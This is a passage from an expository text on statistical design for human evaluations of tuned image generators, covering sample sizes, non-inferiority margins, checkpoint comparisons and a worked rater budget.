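For estimating an average rating, one pair of images for each of 400 prompts is more informative than four pairs for each of 100. Judging variety, however, takes several images per prompt. If a base model is equally likely to draw "a portrait of a doctor" as a man or a woman, two images will show the same gender half the time, four images 12.5% of the time, and eight less than 1% of the time. Eight images per prompt from each model, as in DrawBench's original protocol, are therefore a reasonable minimum for judging variety.

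Raters can give a single verdict comparing two sets of eight samples, so the number of prompts still determines statistical power. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) reports that with far fewer concepts, human ratings no longer showed a significant difference between Imagen 3 and Imagen 2.5.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no harm"

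A small enough study will find no significant harm in almost any model. Lee makes the same point more generally: a comparison may show no significant difference because it has too few judgements, even if the models are not equal.

Even in a larger study, a non-significant result does not show that nothing changed. In *Alchemist*, Startsev, Ustyuzhanin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five generators on 3,350 selected images, without a reward, and compared each with its base model on 500 prompts. Match to the prompt did not change significantly for most of the models, and the researchers concluded that the gains in appearance had not compromised it. The fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large won 49% of the comparisons on prompt match, but with 500 verdicts the 95% interval is about 45% to 53%, so a modest loss remains possible. The same model won only 41% of comparisons on fidelity, a significant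 decline that seems inconsistent with the researchers' general description of the fidelity losses as marginal.

A non-inferiority test is more useful. Before the study, the researchers set a margin, the largest loss they would accept. They conclude that the tuned model is not materially worse only if the whole 95% interval lies above that margin. The examples below are invented and use a margin of 45%.

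| Result | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of 100 verdicts | 40% to 60% | Inconclusive |
| 50% of 800 verdicts | 46.5% to 53.5% | No loss beyond the margin |
| 48% of 4,000 verdicts | 46.5% to 49.5% | A real loss, but within the margin |
| 40% of 800 verdicts | 36.6% to 43.4% | A loss beyond the margin |

The first two models have the same win rate, but only the larger study supports a claim of safety, which gives developers who want to make that claim a reason to collect more data. If the two models are truly equal, a study needs about 784 prompts to have an 80% chance of passing, the same number it needs to detect a 55% win rate.

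When ties are common, the margin (for example, −10 points) should apply to wins minus losses as a percentage of all prompts, so that ties count as evidence that people see no difference. If half of all verdicts are ties and the models are equal, about 392 prompts are enough for that margin.

Unlike an ordinary significance test, this test becomes easier for a damaged model to pass when careless raters pull results towards a tie. The study therefore needs control pairs with a known difference, such as base images next to images from a checkpoint that the developer has deliberately tuned for far too long. If raters can't see that damage, a pass is weak evidence that the model is sound. Setting the margin requires a judgement about how much loss users would accept, and fidelity and alignment should each have their own margin. A one-in-ten loss of readable lettering might be unacceptable in a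 poster tool but trivial in a landscape generator.

### Several checkpoints

Comparing only the final model with the base model can't show whether quality peaked earlier. In the RAFT experiment described above, the tuned model was level with its base after one round and far behind after three. Rating an early, a middle and a final checkpoint on the same prompts and seeds shows the direction of change, provided researchers choose the checkpoints in advance, for instance at equal intervals of reward.

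Comparing two checkpoints directly takes fewer prompts than comparing each with the base model. Suppose the middle checkpoint beats the base 60% of the time and the final one beats it 55% of the time. Detecting that difference through the two comparisons with the base could take about 1,500 prompts. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the final checkpoint would win about 45% of direct comparisons with the middle one, and detecting that difference takes about 750 prompts.

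Startsev and colleagues used 128 prompts to choose checkpoints and settings and a separate 500 for the final test, all from PartiPrompts. A study of reward tuning should also use separate prompts for selection and final testing, ideally from different sources.

### A budget for one study

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a tuned image generator is materially worse than its base model in fidelity or alignment, and whether it was better halfway through tuning. The study uses 800 new prompts in four slices of 200. Each verdict comes from three of the sixty raters, who answer separate questions about fidelity and alignment. In Otani and colleagues' study, raters took a median of 18 seconds to grade one image on both, so the developer allows 40 seconds per pair.

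| Task | Amount | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Write and check prompts | 800 × 3 minutes | 40.0 |
| Final model against base | 2,400 judgements × 40 seconds | 26.7 |
| Final model against middle checkpoint | 2,400 judgements × 40 seconds | 26.7 |
| Variety in sets of eight, for 200 of the prompts | 600 judgements × 60 seconds | 10.0 |
| Control pairs, ten per rater | 600 judgements × 40 seconds | 6.7 |
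| Instructions and practice | 60 raters × 10 minutes | 10.0 |

Paying the raters 15 dollars an hour for 80 hours costs 1,200 dollars. That rate is above the 11-dollar minimum that Ku and colleagues set. Paying the prompt writers 30 dollars an hour for 40 hours costs another 1,200 dollars, which brings the total to 2,400 dollars before any platform fees. The study needs about 5,200 images, plus a few for the control pairs. Bhatnagar generated about 258,000 images in roughly 100 GPU-hours, and at that speed 5,200 images would take about two GPU-hours.

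With 800 prompts, the study can detect an overall win rate of 55% or 45%. Within each slice, and in the comparison of variety, it can detect a rate of about 60% or 40%. If the two models are equally good, the chance of passing a non-inferiority test with a margin of −10 points is about 81% without ties and 98% if half the verdicts are ties. The model has to pass on both fidelity and alignment, so with few ties an equally good model could fail at least one by chance about a third of the time. With 1,050 prompts, this would fall to about a fifth.

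Using one rater per verdict instead of three would save about 630 dollars and, with the invented variances above, raise the standard error by about 22%. Halving the number of prompts in the two main comparisons would save 1,000 dollars, but it would raise the standard error by 41% and leave only 100 prompts in each slice.
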